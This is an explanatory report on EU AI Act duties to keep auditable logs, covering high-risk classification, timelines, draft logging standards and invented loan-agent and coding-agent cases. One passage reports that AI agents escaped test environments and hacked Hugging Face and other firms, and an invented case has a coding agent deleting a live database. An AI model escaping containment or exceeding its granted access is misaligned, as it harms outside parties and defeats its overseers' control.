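# Auditable logs and other evidence that AI safety rules require

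## What evidence regulators can ask for about an AI system

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require companies to keep evidence of how they designed and tested their systems and what those systems did in use. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026. Several US states, China, and older regulators of finance and road transport have their own rules. All of these rules raise the question of whether the evidence must include auditable logs. A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. It is auditable if someone outside the company can obtain it, understand it, and check it for alterations and gaps.

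The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says on its overview page *AI Act* that rules are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to judge whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance in hiring. Evidence of what the system did partly solves this problem.

### Roles and supervisors under the AI Act

The Act assigns duties by role, and *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition defines the roles. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. One organisation can be both, since a company that builds a system for its own use also counts as a provider.

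A general-purpose model can do many tasks and serves as a base for other products; the large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. Each of these actions, for example a search, a payment or a command, is a tool call. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the Commission considers in the FAQ that the rules for systems and models already apply to them.

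The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), a system can be classed as high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product or serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. *High-risk AI systems*, published by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists the requirements for these systems, including risk management, technical documentation and the ability to keep logs.

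National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce EU product rules, supervise most high-risk systems. Under *Article 74*, the authority for a bank's lending system is normally the bank's financial supervisor. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, *Article 75* has also given the Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model.

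### Two examples

Two invented cases make the differences between kinds of evidence easier to see.

Suppose a bank builds a loan agent on another company's general-purpose model and runs it under the bank's own name. When someone applies for a personal loan, the agent reads the application, queries a credit bureau, and passes the applicant's details to another firm's fraud agent. The fraud agent replies with a warning, so the loan agent refuses the application, and the applicant complains. The bureau's entry may have been outdated, the fraud agent may have raised a false alarm, the loan agent may have misread a correct file, or the refusal may have been sound. Four companies (the bank, the model's maker, the bureau and the fraud firm) each hold some evidence of what happened, but possibly none of them has the whole sequence.

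The bank is both provider and deployer here. The high-risk list, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons but excepts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the fraud agent alone would not fall under this entry. However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several systems as one where they jointly have a material influence on a decision about an individual. The guidelines extend this principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, and the fraud agent's warning seems to fit that description. They are only a draft, though, and will not be binding even in final form. The Commission notes in the companion draft on general principles (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

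In the second case, a software company sells a general coding agent built on its own model. A small online retailer gives the agent access to its servers and asks it to clear out old test data. The agent runs a command that deletes the retailer's live database. The instruction may have been ambiguous, or the agent may have mistaken one database for another. The retailer may also have granted far more access than the job needed.

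None of the listed uses seems to apply here. Under the same draft guidelines, a system's class depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and this provider sells a programming tool. If the coding agent is not classed as high-risk, the logging duty for high-risk systems does not apply to it, however much damage it does. The AI Office would supervise the software company on any other duties that apply, while the retailer, as an unrelated deployer, would remain under its national authority.

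### Five kinds of evidence

An authority investigating either case might want technical documentation, test results, logs, incident reports, and the findings of inspections or audits. What each of these can prove about the system's behaviour in use depends mostly on who produced it and when.

Technical documentation is the provider's file on how it designed and tested a system and how it meant others to use it. *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to write this file before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents, which include the intended purpose, the version, the main design choices, any pre-trained systems from third parties, the ways the system interacts with other AI systems, the foreseeable sources of risk, and the plan for monitoring after release. The bank's file should therefore disclose that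 the loan agent consults a fraud agent and what the designers meant the loan agent to do with a warning, but it will not contain the warning about this applicant. An authority can use the file to show that the bank built something other than what it described, but only after learning from another source what the agent did.

Test results are legally part of the same file. Annex IV requires the testing procedures, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Test results deserve separate treatment because they record how the system behaved, whereas the rest of the file mostly records intentions. However, the tester chose the cases, and most of the testing took place before release. Suppose the bank's tests found that the loan agent wrongly refuses two in every hundred creditworthy applicants. A supervisor could use that figure to decide whether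 the agent is fit for lending, but not to determine whether the person who complained was wrongly refused. Likewise, a thousand test tasks without a destructive command would make the retailer's loss surprising but would not explain it.

The Act also provides for temporary tests in real-world conditions. These bring the cases closer to ordinary use, but the system keeps running after the test ends. The "test logs" mentioned in Annex IV are records of testing, though the phrase can be misread. A provider could hold a complete set of them without having recorded any loan decisions.

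Logs are created during use. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically, and *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control. The aim is traceability, which is how well someone can follow a system's past operation from its records. For an agent, the fullest record is a transcript, the complete text of one run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The loan agent's transcript would contain the bureau's reply and the fraud agent's warning in the order they arrived. An investigator could probably use it to rule out some of the competing explanations the same day. The coding agent's transcript would contain the retailer's exact instruction and the exact command that followed.

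Even a good log holds only the events that somebody designed the system to record. The bank's log can include the fraud agent's answer, but not the data behind that answer, which the other firm holds. A sequence of events also doesn't explain why the system made a decision. Written reasoning helps, but it is itself an output of the model and may not match what drove the decision. If the bank can edit its log without leaving a trace, the log is about as reliable as the bank's own account of what happened.

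An incident report exists only if something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last category could apply if the loan agent refused the applicant because of ethnic origin, but a refusal based on an outdated credit bureau entry looks like a weaker case.

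The deleted database might well count as serious harm to property, but Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) points to a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk on a European scale from the most advanced capabilities. One retailer's loss probably would not trigger that duty, so the deletion may never be reported to any authority.

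An authority that receives a report learns that the provider knew of the harm and what the provider believes happened. The law allows the first version to be incomplete. The provider also conducts the investigation that follows, but must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority therefore starts with an account from a party that has an interest in the outcome.

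Inspections and audits can correct for that if whoever carries them out is independent. Before a system goes on the market, the assessor is often not independent. Under *Article 43*, the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance without an outside body. For some other systems, including certain biometric ones, an outside assessor called a notified body takes part. Under *Annex VII*, this body must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, neither of which records what the system did for a particular user.

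Regulators have wider powers after release. Market surveillance authorities can obtain a system's documentation and the data sets used to develop it, and under stricter conditions its source code. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, gave the AI Office a longer list of powers over the systems it supervises. AI Office officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data and records, and question staff. The Office can also order a company to retain data, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors.

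An inspector with such powers can compare the file, the staff's answers and the operating records, and find errors in the company's account. But the inspector arrives after the event, and an order to retain data only protects what still exists. It cannot restore a tool call that the system never recorded or a transcript that the company has already deleted. Providers also rely on the records to establish what their systems did, so poor logs usually weaken incident reports as well as inspections.

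### What "the rules require auditable logs" means

A rule requires auditable logs from a particular AI system only if five conditions hold, so finding the word "logs" in a statute is not enough to confirm the requirement.

1. The rule covers the system and is in force. The EU's logging duty for systems like the loan agent applies only from December 2027, and the coding agent may fall outside it at any date.
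2. The rule requires the system to record the events that matter, in enough detail for an outsider to follow them. A log that held only the start and end time of each run would still be a log, and it would solve neither case.
3. Someone has to keep the records, and for long enough. An applicant may take months to complain.
4. An outsider can detect alterations and gaps. Engineers call a record tamper-evident if they have built it so that a later change can be detected, though not necessarily prevented.
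5. Someone outside the company can obtain the records. It matters who that is, since a right for the financial supervisor does not by itself put anything in the applicant's hands.

A rule may meet some of these conditions and fail others, and the effects depend on which ones it fails. If a rule does not cover the coding agent, or does not require it to record commands, the retailer may find that no useful record exists. If a rule requires detailed records to be kept for years but does not address alterations, an inspector has to trust that they are complete. Such records can still be valuable, particularly where the credit bureau or the fraud firm holds a matching record of the exchange. If a rule requires excellent records but gives outsiders no access to them, they mainly help the company's own engineers.

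Evidence that companies keep voluntarily is separate from evidence that rules require. The coding agent's provider might keep complete, tamper-evident transcripts because it needs them to fix faults, and might give them to the retailer on request. Those logs would be auditable, but no rule would require them, so the provider could stop keeping them at any time.

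## Which AI systems must keep logs, and from when

The EU AI Act imposes its logging duties only on high-risk systems. Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, and Articles 19 and 26 cover how providers and deployers keep the logs. It can be hard to determine whether an AI agent is high-risk, and so whether these duties apply to it.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 creates two routes into the class. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or that is itself such a product. It applies only if an outside body must assess the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger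 health or safety.

The regulation also stopped the logging articles from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For products such as medical devices, the Commission can limit individual duties, including logging, where the product's own law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Some device makers may therefore keep records mainly under medical device law.

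The other route depends on the list of uses in Annex III, which the European Commission treats as exhaustive in its draft guidelines on these uses. A system with an equally consequential but unlisted use stays outside the class until the Commission amends the list. For example, the list includes pricing life insurance for individuals but not pricing car insurance.

For lending, the draft classifies a system that evaluates a person's ability and willingness to repay as high-risk, but not a separate tool that only sets the interest rate, even if that tool uses the result of the evaluation. The draft also excludes systems that assess only companies. It excludes systems intended solely for credit that the Commission considers non-essential, such as travel loans, if the provider shows that it intends no other use. The loan agent handles personal loans in general, so it seems clearly covered. Having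 a bank officer sign off each refusal would not change this, because human involvement does not alter the system's purpose.

### The exemption for minor roles

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the class if the system falls under a listed use but has only a minor role in the decision. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
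- it detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it prepares material for an assessment.

Under the Commission's draft, software that translates applications for public benefits can qualify, because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. Software that labels documents as more or less useful to the case handler probably cannot, because the labels affect the assessment.

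The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. If it decides that the system does, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it does not have to keep logs. An authority can later overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. By then the system may have run for years without recording the events that would show how much it influenced decisions.

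The loan agent cannot use this exemption because it profiles every applicant. Article 6(3) excludes any system that profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects, such as someone's economic situation. The draft also denies the exemption to a component of an agentic system if the components' joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The bank therefore could not leave the step that reads the application unlogged by treating it separately.

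The fraud agent is harder to classify, because the draft's principle for linked agents seems to conflict with its exception for fraud detection, which applies even if a lender uses the output to assess creditworthiness. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the fraud firm's agent as unregulated on its own, and the bank's combined system, including its exchange with the fraud agent, as high-risk. The bank would then have to log the warning it received, but the fraud firm would not have to log how its agent produced it.

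### The timetable and existing systems

The July amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, including all three logging articles.

| | Original Act | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules apply to Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules apply to AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cut-off for treating a system as already on the market | 2 August 2026 | The date on which the rules start for that kind of system |
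| Deadline for existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, so there is not yet a finished harmonised standard for designing logs.

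Article 111 exempts systems from the Act if they are already on the market or in service when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. According to the recitals to the amendment, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off can therefore keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

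Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and Article 111 "a loophole", according to the website Agent Liability EU. The objection that a high-risk system launched before December 2027 could avoid the requirements indefinitely has some merit. Under the original dates, a credit-scoring system launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it can run without the Act's logs for as long as its design stays the same, so providers have a reason to launch early.

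How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This test is awkward to apply to an older system that never had such an assessment.

Suppose the bank launches the loan agent in March 2027 and moves it to a newer model in 2028. An authority could argue that the bank has changed the part of the design that matters most, because the new model may judge the same application differently. The bank could argue that it merely replaced a component, but the authority's argument looks stronger. If courts accept the authority's argument, the loophole would probably close fairly soon for agents, because their makers often replace the underlying model.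 It could stay open much longer for a conventional scoring program that nobody needs to update.

Other critics consider the high-risk rules excessive and say the delay changes little, since companies will face the same obligations sixteen months later. They are largely right about logging for Annex III uses, because the amendment left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. It did reduce burdens elsewhere, for instance by letting somewhat larger companies use the simplified technical documentation already open to small and medium-sized ones. The two complaints are compatible, because Article 111 benefits companies with systems already in use, while later entrants must meet the obligations in full.

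### The Commission's guidance on agents

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have issued final guidelines on how the classification rules apply to agents. It published a draft of its classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed them as a draft after the July amendment. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July cover the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

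In its FAQ page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The harder cases therefore depend mainly on the text of the Act and on draft guidance that could still change.

### A general agent with no stated high-risk use

Under the European Commission's draft on general principles, an agent would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An agent advertised for "any office task" could therefore be high-risk even if the provider never mentions hiring or credit. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the provider's marketing promoted it. The argument for this approach is that a provider who advertises an agent for every task intends it to be used that way, and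 that providers could otherwise avoid the rules by keeping their descriptions vague.

The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring the providers and deployers of chatbots and agents under the high-risk requirements. Critics of the draft can draw two good arguments from the Act. First, it defines a system's purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context, and distinguishes that purpose from foreseeable misuse. Second, Article 25 covers general-purpose systems that start outside the high-risk class and enter it when someone changes their purpose, which would seldom happen if every unrestricted agent were already high-risk.

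However, the Act's definition of purpose also covers promotional material, so an advertisement showing the agent sorting job applications is evidence of what the provider intends. The Commission's position seems convincing for a provider that promotes a listed use, but less so for one that merely fails to rule it out. If the final guidelines keep the draft's approach, cautious providers will probably exclude the listed uses explicitly in all their materials.

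### A deployer that changes the purpose

A deployer can also make an agent high-risk. Under Article 25(1), a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the online retailer started using its coding agent to rank job applicants, a listed high-risk use, it would become the system's provider and would have to make sure that the system can produce the required logs. The software company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

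It is less clear whether giving an agent a new instruction counts as changing its purpose. It seems better to read the Act as saying that it does, at least where a company makes the new use a regular part of its work. Article 25(1) expressly includes general-purpose systems, and people mostly repurpose these by instructing them differently, so the rule would rarely apply to them if instructions never counted. The retailer could still argue that the Act defines purpose by the provider's own materials, which an instruction doesn't change, and that ranking applicants with a coding tool is simply misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

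A small deployer might struggle to meet the logging duty because it often cannot alter the agent's code. The amendment therefore specifies what help the original provider must give: technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. Authorities can fine a provider that refuses. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The software company can easily add such a statement, which would leave the retailer with a provider's duties but no right to assistance. If the retailer could not add the logging itself, it would have to stop using the agent for hiring.

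### Internal tests that reach outside systems

The Act's research exemptions became controversial in 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after their agents escaped from test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, with some arguing that the tests are exempt as research.

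Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company testing a future product would struggle to show that this is its sole purpose. It could more easily rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

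A developer could argue that it had not released the version under test and had meant the test environment to be closed. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check compliance. An agent that unexpectedly breaks out of a simulation does not fit that definition well. The location of the test may also matter. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's text, which covers providers, wherever they are based, that place systems on the EU market, but a system that has never left an American laboratory is not on that market.

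The opposing argument is that the agents acted on other companies' computers, and the exception for real-world testing presumably exists because such tests expose people outside the experiment to risk. A developer that deliberately gave a test agent internet access would find it harder to call the test a simulation. The exemption also ends once a company releases a system or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. A developer could not rely on the exemption for a model already on sale, even if the agent built around that model was new.

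On balance, the text supports the exemption for a developer whose sealed environment failed, but supports it less for one that connected the agent to the internet. The dispute probably matters less for logs than it appears to, because even if the exemption fails, Articles 12, 19 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, and a hacking test is not in itself a listed use. The exemption matters more for the separate duties on general-purpose models.

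### Agents on a person's own computer

The Act's high-risk rules don't require anyone to keep logs for a free agent program that someone downloads and runs at home to manage their email. That person may be the only one who ever sees the agent's records. The program's developer can be a provider even if it charges nothing, as long as it supplies the program commercially. However, Article 2(12) exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties. The user is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity.

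The result is different if a self-employed recruiter uses the same program to rank applicants, because this is professional activity with a listed purpose. The open-source exemption then no longer decides the outcome. The developer could argue that it published a general tool and that the recruiter became the provider by turning it into a hiring system. The recruiter could reply that the program was high-risk from the start because the developer advertised it for any office task.

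Under the Commission's draft, the outcome would depend largely on the developer's own descriptions. The recruiter seems to have more practical control, because they choose the settings and hold any log on a private machine that the developer cannot see. But the developer decided what the program records, and a recruiter who cannot program may be unable to add a missing log.

A private landlord who uses a self-hosted agent to judge whether a prospective tenant can afford the rent is a borderline case. The Commission's draft counts housing among the essential services for which credit assessment is high-risk. Article 2(10) exempts private individuals whose use is purely personal, but letting a flat for income may not qualify. The exemption also covers only deployers' duties, so it might not apply if the landlord became a provider by changing the agent's purpose. The Commission's FAQ on agents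 does not address self-hosting, and an authority would probably not learn of the agent unless the tenant complained.

### Coverage in the two examples

The loan agent is high-risk, and the bank is its provider. If the bank first puts the agent into service on or after 2 December 2027, the logging duty applies from the first day. If the bank does so earlier, the duty applies only once it significantly changes the agent's design after that date. The AI Act might therefore not require a log of the agent's decision to refuse an applicant in 2028.

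Once the duty applies, the bank cannot pass it on to the model's maker. But Article 25(4) requires the maker to agree in writing what information and technical access it will supply so that the bank can comply. The fraud firm would have to make the same kind of agreement if its agent counts as part of the bank's system.

The coding agent is sold as a programming tool, so on the facts given it is outside the high-risk class, and none of the dates in the timetable changes that. It could become high-risk if the software company marketed it for hiring or the retailer began using it for hiring. Even then, the Act might not require a log of the command that deleted the database. For credit-scoring systems with several purposes, the Commission's draft limits the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. If the same approach applies to general agents, the provider would have to record how the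 agent ranked applicants, but not what it did to the retailer's servers.

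## What a log must record

Article 12 governs what a high-risk system must be able to log. The article is short and leaves the provider to decide most of what the logs contain. European and international standards bodies are still writing two technical standards to supply the detail.

### Article 12 clause by clause

Article 12(1) of the EU AI Act, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. A log that staff write by hand therefore does not meet the requirement. The recording function must work for as long as the system does, but other articles set how long each entry must be kept.

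Read literally, "technically allow" requires only that the system be capable of recording, so a provider could comply by building a recorder that its customers then switch off, leaving no logs to keep. This reading seems weak in practice, because Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions, which can include leaving the recorder on. The bank both provides and deploys the loan agent, so it would struggle to explain why it built a recorder and did not use it.

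Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so the system must be able to record events relevant to three goals.

The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. "Risk" here has a narrower meaning than usual, taken from EU product law. It covers potential harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. For the loan agent, relevant events might include refusals that cluster in certain postcodes, or incomplete bureau replies. A new underlying model could be a substantial modification, so the log should at least identify the version that handled each application.

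The second purpose is post-market monitoring, the provider's duty under Article 72 to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. The third is the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). An employer that buys a hiring tool, for example, needs to notice when the tool starts rejecting nearly everyone, and the log may be the employer's only way to see how the tool works.

Article 12(3) is the only part that lists specific contents, and it applies only to remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A police system that checks faces in a station against a watchlist is an example. Its logs must be able to hold at least:

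- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

If the police stop the wrong person, a reviewer can use these fields to find the image, the watchlist and the officers who confirmed the match. The list is less useful when the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, because Article 12(3) requires the log to include the input only if there was a match. The list also omits the software version and the similarity score.

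### What the text leaves open

The Act does not define an event. An event could be an entire loan decision, one query to the credit bureau, or a single step in the model's reasoning. The Act also gives no scale for how much traceability suits a purpose. A system that refuses loans presumably needs more traceability than one that routes documents within a court. But the provider decides first, and an authority may not examine that decision until something has gone wrong.

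Article 12 therefore doesn't settle whether the loan agent's log must include inputs, outputs, tool calls or written reasoning. A provider that wants to log less can argue that the legislators would have required input data for every system if they had wanted it, since the biometric list requires it for one kind. But the three purposes in Article 12(2) apply to every high-risk system, and a log that cannot serve them does not comply, even where no list specifies its contents. The bank, for example, could hardly discover that outdated bureau entries were causing refusals if it never recorded the bureau's replies.

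The second argument is stronger for outputs and replies from outside services, because a provider usually needs these to recognise a risk. It also applies to tool calls, at least those that affect the outcome. It is weakest for written reasoning, since a provider could plausibly monitor refusals without it.

Even when the log must cover an input, it may not need to contain a copy. The bank already keeps the application in its loan file, so the log could refer to that file instead, as long as nobody changes the file afterwards.

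### How the European draft standard selects events

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is drafting prEN 18229-1, which addresses Article 12 directly. The May 2026 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time. An expected change that does not happen also counts, so if the credit bureau never answers the loan agent's query, the missing answer is an event.

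Nobody could record everything that fits this definition, so the draft uses risk management to determine what to log. The provider first identifies hazardous situations, which are circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a source of harm. It then assesses their characteristics against a table of traceability levels to determine the additional requirements. If the harm would be irreversible, for instance, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Separate clauses cover events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for post-market monitoring, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. The draft also covers what the instructions for use should tell deployers about the logging.

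If the bank's risk analysis includes the possibility that a false fraud warning leads to a refusal, the bank has to record the warnings. Otherwise, the log may omit them, and the bank will have followed the procedure without producing the record an investigator needs. The draft addresses this by requiring providers to reassess continually which events to log. This can improve the record of the next incident, but it can't recover what the system didn't record during the first.

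The draft also counts damage to property as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with someone's fundamental rights. If the coding agent became high-risk, its provider might argue that the deletion of a shop's database is not harm under this definition, so the log need not record the commands that led to it. The retailer could reply that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property.

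CEN's test for traceability is more precise than the Act's. The logs must allow a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is useful to an inspector, but it tests only conformity. The loan agent could run in the approved version, do nothing except assess loans, and still refuse someone because of a false alarm. The note does not mention the person affected by the decision. A log could arguably satisfy this definition without explaining any individual refusal, although the draft's clauses on hazardous situations may require more.

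### What the international draft adds

The European draft relies on the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 for much of its engineering detail. According to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the draft adapts that standard to the AI Act and maps its clauses to the legal requirements. Smith calls the pair one of the clearest examples of this arrangement in the AI Act programme.

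ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, describes a log entry as a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and sometimes a severity rating. It says a log can include, among other things, inputs, outputs and decisions, but the binding rule is again that the provider selects events according to risk.

The draft groups the triggers, the occasions when a system should write an entry, into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. According to the table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the draft, triggers from operation include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift, a gradual decline in how well the model fits its task.

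The coding agent shows why the choice of trigger matters. The retailer asked it to clear out old test data, and as far as the agent could tell, it succeeded. A log of only the request and that outcome would omit the command that deleted the live database. The draft lists communication between a system and its components, and the use of external data, as possible sources of log information. A provider that included them would capture the command, but the draft lets the provider decide whether to do so based on its assessment of risk.

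The draft also separates required from recommended information. According to the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, logs must record error codes and messages, the severity of an error, the failed operation, and any retries, fallbacks or escalation. They must also record context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These details describe a crashed program better than a bad judgement, because a loan agent that misreads a payslip and carries on produces no error code. An annex offers an information model, which is a structure for the data, but only as an example.

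Perhaps the most useful requirement concerns the technical documentation, in which the provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. It must also justify any limits it set for privacy or storage reasons, and specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. An authority that finds the fraud warnings missing could therefore demand the reasons for the omission and compare them with the bank's risk analysis.

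ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft's introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow the system down. These are fair reasons not to set a universal list of fields. They are less persuasive for credit decisions, where the score, the threshold and the main external data are known in advance and take up little space.

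### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Neither standard is ready for a provider to rely on. The European draft entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment, on 28 May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027 and marks it "Not Harmonized". The international standard is further along. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, but the project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists the European version as a final draft, and the catalogue gives a publication date of June 2027. The final text may also differ from the 2025 draft described above.

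The Commission does not appear to have cited either standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first such citation under the AI Act, for the quality management standard, on 19 October.

A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, while one that follows an uncited draft has to show for itself that its log satisfies Article 12. If CEN keeps to its schedule, it will publish the standard about six months before December 2027, when the duty starts for uses such as credit scoring. The Commission still has to cite the standard within those six months. The standards bodies have missed earlier deadlines, so the bank will probably have to design its log before it knows the final standard. It would be safer to record too much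 than too little, since the bank can delete surplus entries later but cannot recreate missing ones.

### Two logs of the same refusal

Suppose the bank puts the loan agent into service in January 2028, after the logging duty has started, and the agent refuses an application on 14 March. The first invented log records about as little as Article 12 might allow.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | L-4471 |
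| Start and end | 14 March 2028, 10:02:11 to 10:02:18 UTC |
| Version | Loan agent 3.2 |
| Result | Refused |
| Errors | None |
| Changed by staff | No |

The bank could argue that this log serves each of its purposes. The version number shows when the agent has been modified, and the error field flags some kinds of risk. The bank can use the results to calculate a refusal rate for post-market monitoring, and the last field helps managers see how often staff disagree with the agent. The log might even meet the European draft's definition of traceability, because it identifies the version and shows that the agent was assessing a loan.

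The log does not show why this applicant was unsuccessful. The refusal could have resulted from an outdated bureau entry, a false fraud alarm or a misread file, or it could have been sound. An authority could reasonably object that if the log can't be used to distinguish these four cases, it can't be used to identify situations that present a risk either. That objection seems right to the extent that the bank could have foreseen all four when it designed the agent.

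A fuller log of the same run could look like this.

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.2 | Loan agent | Run L-4471 starts for application 88213. Agent version 3.2, model version 7, lending rules version 18 |
| 10:02:11.9 | Loan agent | Reads the form and payslip (references to both files). Extracts: net monthly income €2,900, rent €850, requested loan €8,000 |
| 10:02:12.3 | Loan agent | Sends request B-9021 to the credit bureau: name, date of birth, address |
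| 10:02:13.0 | Credit bureau | Replies to B-9021: one unpaid bill of €240, last updated April 2026 |
| 10:02:13.4 | Loan agent | Sends request F-3307 to the fraud agent: name, address, employer, account number |
| 10:02:16.8 | Fraud agent | Replies to F-3307: warning, fraud score 0.78, reason "address mismatch" |
| 10:02:17.1 | Loan agent | Calculates repayment score 0.64. Pass mark 0.60, result: pass |
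| 10:02:17.2 | Loan agent | Applies rule 18.4, "refuse if fraud score is 0.75 or higher". Result: refuse |
| 10:02:17.9 | Loan agent | Stores its written reasoning and the refusal letter. Run ends; no staff review |

An investigator can now compare the extracted figures with the form and payslip to see whether the agent misread them. If they match, the next thing to check is the bureau's entry, which is almost two years old and may be wrong. However, an unpaid bill would normally lower a repayment score, and the applicant passed anyway, so correcting the entry would not have changed the result. The fraud score of 0.78 triggered rule 18.4, which led to the refusal. The investigator still needs to determine whether the fraud agent was right about the address, and whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold for refusing someone without a staff review.

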